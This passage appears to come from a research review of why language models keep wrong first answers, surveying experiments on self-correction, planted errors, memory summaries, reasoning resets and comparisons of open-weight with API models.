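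Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with wrong answers. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3", and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer was the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

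If a model recovers from 80% of the errors attributed to the user and 28% of those attributed to itself, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models was 64.5%, over test sets ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. None were reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the models could often correct the same error in a user's message.

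Attribution may not explain the whole effect either, because changing whose error it is also changes where the error appears. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has reached a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of attribution and position. In a two-stage test, the model always starts a new reply after reading the evidence, so it gets a second chance to answer, which it doesn't get when continuing its own sentence.

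The blind spot is also much less striking for errors that models made themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and these are the ones they could have corrected earlier but didn't. They may not be able to recognise the rest under any label, so changing the label leaves most of these real mistakes uncaught.

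#### Adding "Wait"

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after an error of its own 11.7% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with its reasoning mode on.

The likely reason is that a language model continues text according to patterns it learned in training, and "Wait" is usually followed by second thoughts. Tsui counted such words in collections of example answers used to train models. The typical answer contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections generated by reasoning models.

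To test whether training was the cause, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 worked answers from one of those two collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics even though more than 98% of these answers were on other subjects, so it seems to have learned a habit of rechecking. The trained model still reached the right answer on only 36% of the school mathematics problems after an error of its own, compared with 56% after a user's error.

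The experiment could not test whether "Wait" also makes models abandon right answers, because every planted answer was wrong. Zhang's tests, in which models gave up right answers when urged to switch, suggest that this risk matters. The experiment also added no new evidence, so it shows that "Wait" prompts a model to use what it already knows, but not whether the word makes a model read a new document more carefully.

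#### Changing the model's internal state

Tsui also tried to produce the same effect without changing the text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called activations. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between reading an error as the model's own and reading it as the user's. Subtracting this difference at one layer made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B correct more of their own errors. Subtracting more of it had a larger effect, up to a point, while random changes of the same size mostly did little.

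A difference in activations measured on school mathematics problems also worked on the other test sets, so it probably represents who is speaking rather than the topic of the error. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction. Models therefore seem to have at least two separate triggers for correcting themselves, one related to the speaker and one to words that signal doubt.

#### Naming an error and fixing it

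In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the researchers planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, before asking, they repeated the false step word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows the percentage of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly rejected the false step.

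| Model and task | Not repeated | User | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

At least one label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, which could be chance, so repetition alone doesn't explain these increases. Separating the step from the surrounding text with brackets or a neutral tag helped more, raising Qwen's rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%. The memory label raised it to 70.0%.

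The models' final answers hardly improved, though. They had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step. The new labels mostly made them report an error they would otherwise have left out. That helps readers who rely on the written reasoning, but it would make little difference in a two-stage test, which scores the final answer.

In some settings, the label on a reasoning step's source can affect a model's final answer. On problems Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a false step about 83% of the time when the step was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same step was labeled as coming from outside. When the outside source was presented as a memory and the prompt told Qwen to treat it as true and not to verify it, Qwen adopted the false step in 70% of cases.

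#### Accepting a correction to one's own work

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models resist corrections to their own writing. Such resistance would be expected if models generally favored what they had written. Four models wrote texts that had to meet simple requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a given word. A program identified drafts that broke a requirement and confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. For comparison, a different model judged the same edit.

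Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models were attached to their own drafts. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

Attachment could still be larger than the interval's upper limit of 2.7 points, because the outside judges came from different model families and varied widely in strictness. They rejected 8.8% of the edits to GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 43.6% of those to Llama's, while the four models that wrote the drafts each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. A strict outside judge could hide some of a model's real attachment to its own draft. All four models were also mid-range, and the requirements left little room for taste.

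The models' stated reasons for rejecting edits don't suggest attachment to their first answers either, though such reasons are weak evidence of the actual cause. Another model classified 38 of the 39 rejections as complaints about the edit, for example that adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme.

These results are compatible with the blind spot because the tasks differ. Tsui's models had to notice an error unprompted, while the models in this study only had to judge a specific edit. Full evidence falls in between, because the document contains the fact that contradicts the first answer, but the model has to find it and recognise the conflict. Whether the model wrote the first answer itself should matter less as the evidence gets closer to an explicit correction.

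### Keeping or losing the original facts

A model may also keep a wrong answer because the facts needed to work out the right one are no longer available to it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) distinguishes this from entrenchment, where the model keeps its answer even though the facts are available.

In one of Kwon's problems, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The conversation includes a false note that the pens come to $27, which leads the model to a total of $55 instead of $46. Several more turns build on the wrong figure. A correction then either says vaguely that there is an error ("something above is wrong, recheck") or identifies the pens subtotal as the mistake. Neither version gives the right number.

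When the whole conversation stayed in its context, Llama 3.1 8B could recover after one turn of building on the error: the vague correction worked 42% of the time and the specific one 79%. After eight turns, these rates fell to 4% and 50%. The prices were visible throughout, so the decline is due to entrenchment. It was uneven, however, and each figure comes from only 24 trials.

Adding unrelated text after the error raised the success rate of the vague correction from 17% to 50%. This supports the idea that a first answer loses influence as it moves further back in the context.

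#### When only a note survives

Many assistants carry information from one session to the next in a short summary. Kwon simulated this by starting a new session with only a note from the old one, then giving the model the specific correction. When the note contained only the wrong total, neither Llama nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered. Padding the note with filler text made no difference. When the note contained the prices and quantities, both models recovered at least 99% of the time.

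The successful note included the facts and also left out the wrong total, so either difference could explain its success. To separate them, Kwon tested a note that contained both the facts and the wrong total. Llama recovered 95% of the time with this note and 100% with the facts alone, while two larger Claude models recovered every time with either note. Nearly all of the failure therefore came from the missing facts, and the wrong total accounted for about five percentage points in Llama.

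Llama did worse when the note also included the false subtotal for the pens. When the note contained the facts, the false subtotal and the wrong total, Llama recovered between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how the note was arranged. The false subtotal seems to have hurt recovery more than the wrong total did, perhaps because Llama reused the subtotal instead of recalculating it.

An old answer without its source can be worse than no memory. When the note was blank, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. When it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions when they were free to, but when they had to fill in a required number field, they repeated the wrong total between 72% and 100% of the time.

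The remedy is to tell the model that writes the note to keep the inputs to a calculation and drop the result. Recovery rates were between 49% and 88% when a weak model wrote the note, and 100% when a frontier model did. This works when the inputs are short and easy to identify, as in a shopping list, but fails when they no longer fit in the note.

Losing the source cannot explain why a model repeats its error in a two-stage test, because the full evidence contains the necessary facts. Lost sources are more likely to explain errors in products that summarise old conversations. In the Wilder case, if the summary keeps only "Wilder was born in Austria", the model has no evidence to check when the user later says that the birthplace looks wrong. A model with a search tool can recover the facts, but only if it uses the tool.

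### Clearing the answer or the reasoning too

The false subtotal suggests that the steps behind an answer may matter more than the answer itself. *The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) tested this directly with diffusion language models. These models start with a blank response and fill in words at any position over repeated passes, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Researchers can therefore blank out part of an unfinished response and let the model fill it in again.

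Liao and Li gave three such models, Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts from different documents. Each model had 32 passes to write its reasoning and answer. The models received the evidence at pass 20, by which time they had usually settled on an answer. At pass 24, the researchers left everything in place, cleared only the answer, or cleared both the answer and the reasoning.

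With correct evidence, the models answered 41.3% of the questions correctly with their first answer and reasoning left in place, 55.6% when they had to redo only the answer, and 96.7% when they had to redo the reasoning as well. When they redid both without useful evidence, they answered only 33.6% correctly, so the gain came from the evidence, not the second try.

A second experiment, with 100 questions and no answer options, included a fresh full-evidence control, in which the model started fresh with the same evidence in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers.

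| Model | Answer cleared | Answer and reasoning cleared | Fresh start with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 54 | 57 |
| iLLaDA | 4 | 67 | 70 |

With the old reasoning removed, LLaDA and iLLaDA did about as well as if they had never answered, so that reasoning caused almost all of the problem. Dream did equally well in all three conditions, so the effect depends on the model. Liao and Li do not establish why Dream differs.

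#### What the old reasoning contributes

Liao and Li tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by moving it between runs on the same multiple-choice question. When they put reasoning that a model had written with false evidence into a run with correct evidence and had the model fill in the answer again, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 48.2% when they put reasoning based on correct evidence into a run with false evidence. Shuffling the words of the transferred reasoning removed these effects, so they depended on coherent text and not on particular words.

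Clearing only the most influential words of the reasoning worked less well than clearing everything. On 50 questions, the researchers ranked each word of the reasoning by how much removing it changed the model's answer. Clearing the top 75% along with the answer gave 70% accuracy, compared with 46% for clearing the answer alone and 99% for clearing everything. The old conclusion seems to be spread through the reasoning, so even the least influential quarter of the words can bring it back.

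Ordinary chat models can't go back and change part of a reply, but a researcher can delete the reasoning from their context. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, leaving out the model's earlier turn made corrections far more effective. That turn contained both the reasoning and the answer, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

#### The cost of starting again

Clearing the reasoning also discards good reasoning. In an arithmetic task, Dream was right 64% of the time when the correct evidence had arrived early and only its answer was cleared. Clearing the reasoning as well cut accuracy to 38%. When the evidence arrived late, also clearing the reasoning raised accuracy from 26% to 38%. A complete reset gives the same result regardless of when the evidence arrived, so whether it helps depends on how good the old reasoning was.

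A reset also makes a model follow false evidence. When Liao and Li altered the documents to support a wrong answer, the models answering multiple-choice questions chose that answer 90.0% of the time after starting over. A product that reset the model whenever a new document appeared would need a separate way to decide whether to trust the document.

### Which remedies researchers have tested with evidence

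A remedy for persistence has to get the model to correct wrong first answers when it receives real evidence, and it should not make the model abandon right ones. The table compares the experiments on both points.

| Change | What the model received after its first answer | Could the test detect lost right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the answer | Advice with no facts behind it | Partly, since it included right answers but reported only switches |
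| Adding "Wait" | Nothing new | No, every planted answer was wrong |
| Changing the label | The false step again | No, in the main test |
| Training on corrections | Nothing new | No, every planted answer was wrong |
| Keeping the original facts | Those facts and a correction | No, every earlier answer was wrong |
| Clearing the reasoning | New evidence, correct or false | Yes |

Only the last of these provides evidence after the first answer and includes both right and wrong first answers. Kwon's remedy also uses evidence, but it preserves old facts and doesn't test how a model responds to new ones. In the others, models tried a second time with no documents, or almost none.

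The fresh control used by Pagadala and colleagues amounts to hiding the answer when full evidence arrives, and only Nemotron gained much from it.

The better-supported explanations for why models keep a first answer apply in different situations. Seeing its own answer makes a model more confident when it has little to check the answer against, old reasoning can lead it back to the same conclusion, and missing facts leave it unable to recalculate. Several other explanations look weak in light of these experiments. Gemma did not merely copy its visible answer, and models could often correct planted errors when the errors seemed to be someone else's. A general attachment to their own work fits poorly with how readily models accept good edits.

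None of these explanations fits Nemotron well. It had the full evidence, and its replayed answer was a single sentence with no reasoning. The answer's apparent author was not the main problem either, since Nemotron did even worse when a user insisted on the same wrong answer, though the user's wording was also more forceful. Nemotron may give too much weight to any confident claim in its context, whoever made it. If so, relabeling the claim would probably not help, and the surest fix would be to leave it out.

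## What do differences between open-weight and API models show?

How often a model corrects its wrong first answers may depend more on who trained it, and how, than on whether its weights are open. In the medical tests by Fang and colleagues, the API models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini corrected 85% and 80% of their wrong first diagnoses. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B also corrected 80%, while three other open-weight models corrected between 26% and 56%. OpenAI made all three of the models that corrected at least 80%.

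Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so the claim that API models are better at revising their answers only makes sense if the companies behind them train or run them in ways that help. In that case, API models should revise better on a range of tasks, even when compared with open-weight models of similar strength. Three studies that tested both kinds of model on related questions do not show this pattern, but none was a two-stage test with full evidence.

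### When new facts reverse the right answer

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested nine models on logic puzzles in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A puzzle might state that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The right answer is "yes", but it changes to "no" if the next message adds that the Zibber is an exception to the rule. The models could also answer "unknown". A program worked out the right answer after every new fact, and invented words such as "Zibber" kept the models from relying on memory.

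The two main kinds of puzzle were default reasoning and inheritance reasoning. Default reasoning puzzles used chains of general rules, mixed with irrelevant facts and claims from sources of differing reliability. Inheritance reasoning puzzles used a hierarchy of categories, in which a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it.

Sadhu and colleagues measured anchoring on questions whose right answer at the end differed from the one at the start. The anchoring rate is the percentage of these questions on which the model ended with its initial answer and was wrong. The table gives this rate, followed by the percentage of right answers when a model had been answering "yes" and a new fact counted against that answer.

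| Model | Access | Anchoring, default | Anchoring, inheritance | Right after contrary fact, default | Right after contrary fact, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | API | 2.0 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | API | 43.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Open | 3.2 | 0.4 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Open | 48.3 | 22.0 | 30.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Open | 3.5 | 2.4 | 96.1 | 66.4 |
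| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 4.7 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 68.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Open | 12.2 | 14.2 | 86.8 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open | 39.6 | 63.5 | 38.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 18.9 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 11.9 | 33.8 | 54.9 | 25.5 |

On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 has the second-highest anchoring rate and GPT-5-mini the lowest. The two API models average 23%, and the seven open-weight models average 20% with thinking off. On inheritance reasoning, the API models average 3% and the open-weight models 21%. The API models therefore have a large advantage on inheritance reasoning but none on default reasoning.

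Accuracy after a contrary fact differs even more between the two kinds of puzzle. On default reasoning, the open-weight models with thinking off average 59% and the API models 12%. On inheritance reasoning, the open-weight models average 55% and the API models 85%.

Whether a model reasons before answering seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. The prompt told the models to output only the answer word, so a model with no reasoning mode couldn't work through the puzzle first. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B cut its anchoring rate on default reasoning from 48.3% to 3.2% with the same weights. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, while Sadhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 as a standard model. Qwen3-32B with thinking on and GPT-5-mini had the lowest anchoring rates on both kinds of puzzle, though two Gemma models came close without reasoning.

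A model can have a low anchoring rate and still revise incorrectly. GPT-5-mini almost never ended on an outdated initial answer in default reasoning, yet it was right only 20.3% of the time after a contrary fact. This can happen because the anchoring rate compares only the first and last answers. A model that moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer was "no" would be wrong but would not count as anchored.

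A high rate of keeping the initial answer is also hard to interpret, because there was no control in which the model saw the full evidence without having answered first. GPT-5.1 may have kept its initial answer because giving that answer first made it more likely to repeat it, or because it could not work through a long chain of rules when answering in a single word.

### After opening the right document

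Xiao and Yu's search experiments covered a broader set of models, seven API and three open-weight. They tested the effect of a user's wrong hypothesis and whether the order of search results affects an agent's answer.

In one question, the agent had to find who directed a fictional event, the Stellenbrook Symposium. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results showed one document for each candidate and one neutral document. The agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document.

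The table covers the trials in which the document for the wrong candidate came first. A wrong answer is one in which the agent gave the wrong candidate. The share of wrong answers across all trials is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Access | Opened a document for the right candidate | Wrong after opening it | Wrong in all trials | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | API | 58 of 200 | 0% | 31% | 5% |
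| Haiku 4.5 | API | 175 of 199 | 12% | 23% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | API | 190 of 200 | 16% | 20% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5 | API | 165 of 200 | 34% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | API | 198 of 200 | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | API | 193 of 200 | 69% | 68% | 9% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 192 of 200 | 4% | 8% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next | Open | 159 of 200 | 22% | 38% | 49% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 181 of 200 | 66% | 69% | 23% |

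Fable 5, the seventh API model, is missing from the table because 40 of its 200 responses in this condition were empty.

After opening a document for the right candidate, the API models gave the wrong one in 0% to 69% of trials, with an average of 29%. The open-weight models did so in 4% to 66% of trials, with an average of 31%. Error rates therefore vary widely within each group, but the two groups have similar averages.

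The two lowest rates, those of Opus 5 and GLM-5, are less impressive than they look. Opus 5 opened a document for the right candidate in only 58 of 200 trials. In the other 142, it was counted as giving the wrong candidate 61 times, though Xiao and Yu later found that eight of those answers only mentioned that candidate. GLM-5 rarely gave the wrong candidate because it rarely chose anyone.

Declining to choose may have been the best response. An agent that had opened one document for each candidate had no good reason to prefer either, because it hadn't seen that the collection favoured Ashdown by three documents to two. A wrong choice after reading the opened document is not a failure to revise in the sense of a two-stage test, because the document was only partial evidence and the agent had given no earlier answer. When Xiao and Yu put all five documents in the prompt, they detected an effect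 of order in only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 percentage points.

#### The best support for the claim

API models have more of an advantage in the experiment where the user suggests a wrong hypothesis. The documents in this experiment settle the question better, because records from the time support the right candidate and only later records support the wrong one. After opening evidence against the hypothesis, the six API models with usable results still followed it in 0% to 18% of trials. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-Next did so in 6% of trials, GLM-5 in 25% and MiniMax M2.5 in 45%.

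But these rates leave out the trials in which an agent never opened such evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the hypothesis in none of the 66 trials in which it opened such evidence, yet the hypothesis lowered its overall accuracy by 42.0 points. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 43.5 points. These two API models had the largest losses in the experiment. The open-weight models lost between 21.2 and 34.0 points, while Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no measurable loss. Anthropic's API models therefore differed more from OpenAI's than either group did from the open-weight models.

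Sol's results also show that a model can seem resistant to contrary evidence in one test and not in another. In the experiment on result order, it chose the wrong candidate in 69% of trials after opening a document for the right one. In this experiment, it never chose the wrong candidate after opening contrary evidence.

### When a user questions the answer

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) compared two API models with three open-weight ones on school-level mathematics problems. After each answer, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or asked whether the answer shouldn't be 36. The model received no new evidence. The table shows results for the 2,511 problems that have a solution, with a range where the three follow-up questions gave different rates.

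| Model | Access | First answers right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | API | 97% | 0.5–0.8% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | 98% | 1.7–2.0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 97% | 0.3–3.0% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | Open | 95% | 30.9–43.4% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 85% | 7.8–36.9% | up to 62.1% |

The open-weight DeepSeek model had the highest correction rate, but it lost roughly eight or more right answers for every wrong one it corrected. It had far more right answers than wrong ones to begin with, and it seems to have changed its answers readily whether or not they were right.

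GPT-4o, an API model, and Phi-4, an open-weight model, behaved almost alike. GPT-4o repeated 72% to 73% of its wrong answers, and Phi-4 repeated 75% to 82%. Their writing was also similar. Lachenmaier and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model had written a first reply, and it attributed GPT-4o's replies to Phi-4 as often as to GPT-4o. The two models may have been trained on similar material, which would make comparing them a poor test of whether open-weight and API models differ.

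Claude repeated a smaller share of its errors (57% to 59%), but judging by the published percentages, it had only 51 to correct. It corrected 6 to 12 of them, depending on the follow-up question.

The wording of the challenge had a larger effect on the 2,600 problems that have no solution. When Claude had wrongly given a number, it withdrew the number in 34.0% to 45.9% of cases after the two neutral questions, but in only 13% after the user suggested 36. The comparison between models therefore depends on which challenge the researcher chooses.

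### Other differences between the two groups

In most studies, the open-weight and API models also differ in size, age, training and settings. Any of these could cause a difference in correction rates that looks like an effect of whether the weights are open.

#### Size and age

Researchers who run models themselves tend to choose ones that fit their hardware. The largest open-weight model in *DERELAB* has 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of the GPT models. Size seems to matter in the Gemma family, where the anchoring rate on default reasoning falls from 39.6% to 12.2% to 4.7% as the models get larger. But Llama 3.1 70B was anchored more often than the 8B version on default reasoning and less often on inheritance reasoning, so one can't simply adjust every result for size.

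The models being compared may also differ in age. Lachenmaier and colleagues compared Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model from 2025. Claude's greater stability could come from a year of general progress, its size or its training.

#### Training after the first stage

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This post-training can teach it to defer to users, defend its answers or say that it doesn't know. Developers post-train their models differently, which could explain why a user's wrong hypothesis affected the two GPT-5.6 models so much and three of the Claude models so little. Open-weight models from different developers also differed in the two-stage test by Pagadala and colleagues, where Gemma 4 corrected 95.4% of its confident errors and Nemotron corrected 57.2%.

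#### Hidden reasoning and output limits

Some API models reason at length before they answer, and users see only the answer or a summary. Comparing such a model with an open-weight model told to reply in one word largely tests the effect of reasoning time.

An API service may also remove a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, leaving only the short first answer in context when the full evidence arrives. A model that wrote its reasoning in the visible reply still has all of it in context. Liao and Li found that old reasoning can lead a model back to its old conclusion, so this difference could make the API model look better at revising.

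*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how easily test conditions can differ between open-weight and API models. The models read six reports, three from each of two sources, and estimated the probability of an event. The task did not involve revising a first answer.

| Condition | Four API models | Two open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Original template | Revised template |
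| Output limit | 4,096 tokens, including reasoning | 256 visible tokens |
| Extra instruction | None | Not to show reasoning or write any other text |

Shao and colleagues used the open-weight models to repeat the experiment on other model families, and they compare models only as set up for the study. The results don't show whether a difference between open-weight and API models came from the model, the prompt or the space to reason. In a two-stage test, a short limit on that space could stop a model from checking a new document against its first answer.

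The API models also differed among themselves. At one setting, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran with reasoning on, both gave them a weight of 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna gave them 0.67, both with reasoning off. Haiku and Luna are also cheaper models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

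#### Prompts and decoding

Changing one sentence in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, can affect results more than changing the model. Xiao and Yu added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. When the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, the instruction raised accuracy by 40.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.1 points for GLM-5 but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5. A service may also add its own instructions that the researcher cannot see.

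The order of the questions can create or remove an apparent bias. With default reasoning, Gemma 4 26B-A4B handled supporting and contrary facts about equally well when Sadhu and colleagues asked for its answer first. It did 26 points worse on contrary facts when they first asked whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion.

The software that turns a model's probabilities into words can also differ. Sadhu and colleagues used constrained decoding, which restricts a model to permitted answers, for the open-weight models. They ran the API models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the choice of words less random. This difference probably matters less than reasoning, but it also coincides with the split between open-weight and API models.

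#### Silent changes of version

Shao and colleagues kept all 57,600 responses from their API models because developers can change an API model without changing its name. Other researchers can use the archive to check the analysis, but they can't run a new control condition on the original version if it is no longer available.

Open-weight models avoid this problem only if researchers record which copy they ran. Shao and colleagues used compressed copies of Qwen and Gemma, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. A hosting service may also use compressed copies, and these may not behave exactly like the originals.

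### Different models make different errors

Even under identical conditions, correction rates would not be directly comparable, because each model has its own errors to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek was the most accurate of three models, with 94% of its first answers right. But when asked to try again without new evidence, it corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, while GPT-3.5 and Claude are API models, so these figures could seem to support the claim.

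The paper calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. It could arise even if the models were equally good at revising. In an invented example, models A and B answer 100 questions with little evidence and then receive the full evidence. Neither changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | All right at first | All right at first |
| 50 moderate | 50 wrong, 40 corrected | All right at first |
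| 10 hard | 10 wrong, 5 corrected | 10 wrong, 5 corrected |
| All 100 | 60 wrong, 45 corrected (75%) | 10 wrong, 5 corrected (50%) |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 95% |

Model A has the higher correction rate because most of its errors are on moderate questions, which B answered correctly from the start. On the ten hard questions that both initially got wrong, the two models correct the same number. If A were an API model and B an open-weight model, it would be accurate but misleading to report that API models correct 75% of their errors and open-weight models 50%.

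In the comparison by Lachenmaier and colleagues, Mistral got about 15% of the solvable problems wrong and Claude about 2%, so Mistral probably had many easier errors to correct. Its highest correction rate of 62.1% therefore does not show that it revises better than Claude.

Correction rates are noisy when a model makes few errors. If the test in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* had 500 questions, DeepSeek would have made 30 errors and corrected five, and three more corrections would have brought its rate level with GPT-3.5's. The procedure also affects the correction rate. Repeated rounds of reflection raised Claude's from 29.1% to 60.8%, a far larger change than the gap between any two of the models.

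### A matched comparison

Researchers could easily test part of this question by running the same open-weight model on their own hardware and through a hosted service, with identical prompts and settings. Any difference beyond sampling noise would come from how the service runs the model, for example if it compresses the model or adds hidden instructions.

A test of whether API models revise better than open-weight models should pair each API model with an open-weight model that has a similar release date and similar accuracy in the fresh full-evidence control. Matching on accuracy is more practical than matching on size, which API developers seldom disclose. Both models should have the same output limit, and either both or neither should reason before answering. Where possible, both should come from the same developer, as GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-mini do, because this removes some differences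 in training.

The researchers would then choose questions that both models answer correctly in several fresh runs with the full evidence, since a single success could be luck. They would give both models the same wrong answer, presented as the model's own first answer, followed by the same documents. With this setup, failures would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the question, the quality of the documents or the appeal of a particular wrong answer. If the API model failed on 10 of 200 questions and its open-weight partner on 30, the wrong answer would have lowered the open-weight model's accuracy by 10 percentage points more.

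The researchers should also run a version in which each model keeps its own first answer and reasoning, and compare each model with its own fresh control. They should include correct first answers too, so that the test also measures the corruption rate.

One pair would not be enough to support a claim about all API models. In *DERELAB*, the anchoring rates of the seven open-weight models on default reasoning have a standard deviation of about 17 points with thinking off. If API models varied as much, an unmatched study would need nearly 50 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The studies above include two, seven and two API models. Good matching would reduce the number needed, but models from the same developer resemble one another, so they should not count as fully independent.

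### What open weights allow

Open weights give researchers more ways to find out why a model keeps an answer. They can control every word in its context and measure the probability of each possible answer after each new document. They can also change the model's activations, as Tsui did, or train a copy on examples of self-correction and compare it with the original. If a developer publishes versions of a model from before and after post-training, researchers can test whether post-training made it more or less likely to revise its answers. This would isolate the effect of post-training far better than comparing Llama with GPT.

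An API exposes less of a model than open weights do, and it may block parts of the experiment. Xiao and Yu had to leave out Fable 5 because its safety filter rejected the fabricated records of earlier searches that they wanted to give their agents. A similar filter could also prevent researchers from replaying a wrong answer as the model's own, as Pagadala and colleagues did in their main test.

Researchers can use an API to test predictions from some explanations found with open weights. Tsui's work on activations suggests that models treat their own errors differently from a user's, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o, using a relabelling experiment that did not require access to the model's weights.
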